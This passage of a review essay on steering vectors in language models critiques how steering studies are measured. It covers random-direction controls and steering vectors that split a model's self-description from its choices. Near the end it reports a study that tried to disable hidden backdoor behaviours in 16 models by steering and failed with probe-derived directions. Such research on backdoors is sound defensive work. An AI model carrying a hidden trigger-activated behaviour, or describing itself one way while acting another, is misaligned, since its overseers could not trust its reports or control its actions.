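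Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that directions that don't affect the output are nevertheless abundant, and estimate that they make up about 94% of the directions in Llama-3.1-8B. But they measured which directions the hidden states varied in over 200 prompts, not which directions affect the output. If each prompt supplies one hidden state, 200 of them can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 directions would have shown no variation, whether or not they affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the directions with little variation are the ones that don't affect the output.

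They also tested five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They made each vector v as a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random vector u at right angles to it, and had classifiers score the answers. Adding u hardly changed the scores. With ten random vectors per trait, the average effect size was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible.

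Unfortunately, this is also what one would see if v were the one true direction. Suppose that the later layers detect formality only through the dot product of the hidden state with v. Since u is at right angles to v,

v·(v + u) = v·v,

and the model detects exactly as much formality as before. The test can't distinguish a model with many interchangeable directions from a model with a single direction and some harmless noise.

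The word scores are more revealing. Adding a u as long as v moved them 54% to 105% as far as v itself had, so the later layers don't ignore u. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this change was smaller than the change from swapping v for a random vector of the same length, with ratios between 0.47 and 0.73. A smaller change is expected, because v + u is closer to v than a random vector is. If v has length 1, v + u lies at a distance of 1 from it and a random vector at about √2, so distance alone would give a ratio of 0.71. That explains almost all of the difference in Qwen, where the ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, so there may be a real effect beyond distance there.

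Another comparison tested the difference-in-means vector against one from principal component analysis. The two had similar effects on all five traits, even though their cosine similarities were between −0.54 and 0.32. The most striking case is sentiment in Llama, where the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions but the scores were nearly equal. This would be surprising only if both vectors had changed the sentiment a lot. The reported effect sizes don't show whether they did, because they compare the two vectors only with each other, not with unsteered text.

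So the experiments don't establish the equivalence that Venkatesh and Kurapath describe. They are still right to conclude, more modestly, that successful steering doesn't identify the model's own representation, but other work supports this better. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found similar average effects from vectors with quite different directions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that the fixed vectors which single neurons add to the residual stream steer about as well as trained vectors. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), even random directions could steer when the strength varied with the context, though they rarely worked at a fixed strength. With random directions, the information about when to steer must come largely from the rule that sets the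 strength.

Removing a direction is a more direct test of whether the model uses it. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked four models to answer as a European scholar in 1500. The models then accepted as true 41–89% of the false claims believed at that time, up from 3–6%, and the readings of truth probes shifted with the answers. Yet removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0–13%, so these directions changed with the answers but did little to cause them.

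### Vectors that push some inputs the wrong way

An average effect can also hide what happens on individual inputs. If a vector's effect is +2 on six questions out of ten and −1 on the other four, the average is +0.8, which looks like a success. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were early to check for this. They built contrastive activation addition vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and measured how strongly the model preferred the wanted answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of a line fitted to those seven points gives the vector's effect on one question, and a negative slope means that the vector moves the model away from the wanted answer. On several of the sets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions.

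Answer labels were part of the reason. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B was the wanted answer, which keeps the difference between the letters out of the vector. The models were still easier to steer when the wanted answer had a particular letter, and that letter differed between question sets. Balancing the data can't fix this, because the bias lies in how the model responds to the vector.

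The vectors transferred fairly well to changed prompts, for instance when a new system prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. On average the effect was weaker than under the original prompt, especially in Qwen. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a practical problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

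Later work has confirmed the problem and narrowed down its causes. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested several types of contrasting prompts, using 250 training and 500 test examples for each combination of prompt type and dataset. With every type, 29% to 43% of test examples moved the wrong way, so better formatting of the auxiliary prompts is unlikely to be enough. These percentages probably overstate the harm, because they count tiny shifts that leave the answer unchanged the same as large ones. Vectors were more reliable when the differences averaged to make them pointed in similar directions.

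*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) examines the answer labels further. It measures how far each vector's effect exceeds that of five random vectors of the same length, in units of how much the effect varies between questions. The average effect was 4.94 with the original answer labels and zero with the labels reversed. A vector that acted only on the meaning of the answers should have kept its effect, and one that acted only on the labels should have reversed it, so a value near zero suggests a mixture of the two. In two other answer formats, the effect stayed near 5. Reversing the labels is an easy check, and a multiple-choice result that disappears under it is weak evidence about the behaviour.

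### Risk-taking in words and in choices

New inputs can differ in task as well as wording, and a vector made from descriptions of a trait might change how a model describes itself without changing how it acts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. In two behavioural tests, the models chose how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon, and each further step brought more reward and more risk of loss. The models also filled in two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks.

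Kocielnik and colleagues compared nine ways of making a vector, which fall into four groups:

- **Task instructions**, such as an order to flip as many cards as possible.
- **The model's own choices.** These methods contrast game boards on which the model tends to take many cards with boards on which it takes few, and use no written description of risk.
- **Descriptions of risk-takers** that never mention the tasks. One method in this group follows the recipe for persona vectors.
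- **Personality profiles** that never mention risk, only traits such as being outgoing or imaginative.

For comparison, Kocielnik and colleagues added eight random directions per model at the same layers and strengths. They count an effect as real only if it is above 3.5 standard deviations of the random directions' effects. The table gives each group's median effect in these units.

| Vector made from | Effect on choices | Effect on self-description |
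|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the two kinds of description changed the model's self-description in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed its choices in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and task. Vectors from the model's own choices changed its choices but not its self-description. Even at up to eight times the usual strength, the description vectors did not affect choices. Someone who steered a model to be cautious and checked by asking how cautious it was could therefore be badly misled about how cautiously it would choose.

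Task instructions seem to be the exception, but much of their effect on choices came from cues other than risk. For example, "Flip as many cards as possible" is about large quantities as well as risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such cues, including quantities, task wording and response format, and removed them from the vectors. The instruction vectors then kept only 32% of their effect on choices, compared with 74% for vectors from the model's own choices. This is the leftover problem in subtraction again, and here the leftover accounted for most of the instruction vectors' effect.

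The powerful vectors made from the model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect on the task they weren't made from. This may be because the boards on which a model takes many cards also have better odds. The vector could then mean something like "this board is favourable", which would be of little use in a task with a balloon. The vectors don't seem to represent risk-taking in general.

The vectors that changed choices were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-descriptions. When the researchers removed from a vector everything it shared with the vectors for the other kind of output, it kept 92% to 102% of its effect. The vectors that changed self-descriptions overlapped more with one another. Those from descriptions of risk-takers kept 72% of their effect on average when the researchers removed one other group's directions, but only 7% when they removed all the other groups'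 directions. The effects of several vectors therefore depended on a common set of directions, which again makes it hard to single out one vector as the model's own.

In these experiments, Kocielnik and colleagues also tested whether the effects of vectors add, using vectors that, unlike Hewitt's, were not trained to violate addition. They added a vector that changes a model's choices to one that changes its self-descriptions. In 91% of cases, the sum moved choices and self-descriptions in the same direction. When they reversed the sign of the self-description vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a model could describe itself as cautious while taking more risks. Addition is therefore a good approximation for these vectors. However, the researchers had picked vectors that each had little effect on the output the other was meant to change,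 and addition is most likely to work in that case.

Risk-taking is only one trait, and it is an open question whether honesty or helpfulness splits in the same way. Kocielnik and colleagues also measured choices from the probabilities of single answers, not from long tasks in which a model acts step by step.

### Random directions and written answers

Comparing a steering vector with random directions matters because almost any large change to the hidden states affects the output. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how models represent personas, steered with 50 random directions per layer. Some made the text more "melancholic" or "atmospheric", and others introduced stray concepts such as burdens. A researcher who expected melancholy and tried only one of the "melancholic" directions might have wrongly concluded that it represented melancholy.

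A random direction can also shift a numerical score. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes steering an OLMo model towards and away from a story outcome labelled "social". At the two highest strengths, a random direction lowered the frequency of that outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The vectors under study had much larger effects, at 18 to 34 points relative to the random direction. But a single random direction isn't enough to tell how much such directions differ from one another. Kocielnik and colleagues used eight to estimate this.

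Random directions are a fairly lenient control, because in thousands of dimensions they are nearly at right angles to anything specific the model represents. A stricter control is a vector computed the same way from texts that lack the intended contrast, like the mismatched translations in the work on removing language from sentence embeddings.

A method can fail even the lenient control. In *Ghost Hunt*, a post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. They built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models with probes. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. The comparison matters because a strong enough push may disrupt whatever the model is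 doing, and any resulting drop in the hidden behaviour might be mistaken for evidence that the direction controlled the backdoor.

A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, which suggests that the auxiliary texts were the problem rather than steering itself. But someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger. No single setting disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

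Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks, which usually depend on a single token, can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A test of whether steering harms a model's other abilities therefore has to include long text that the model writes.
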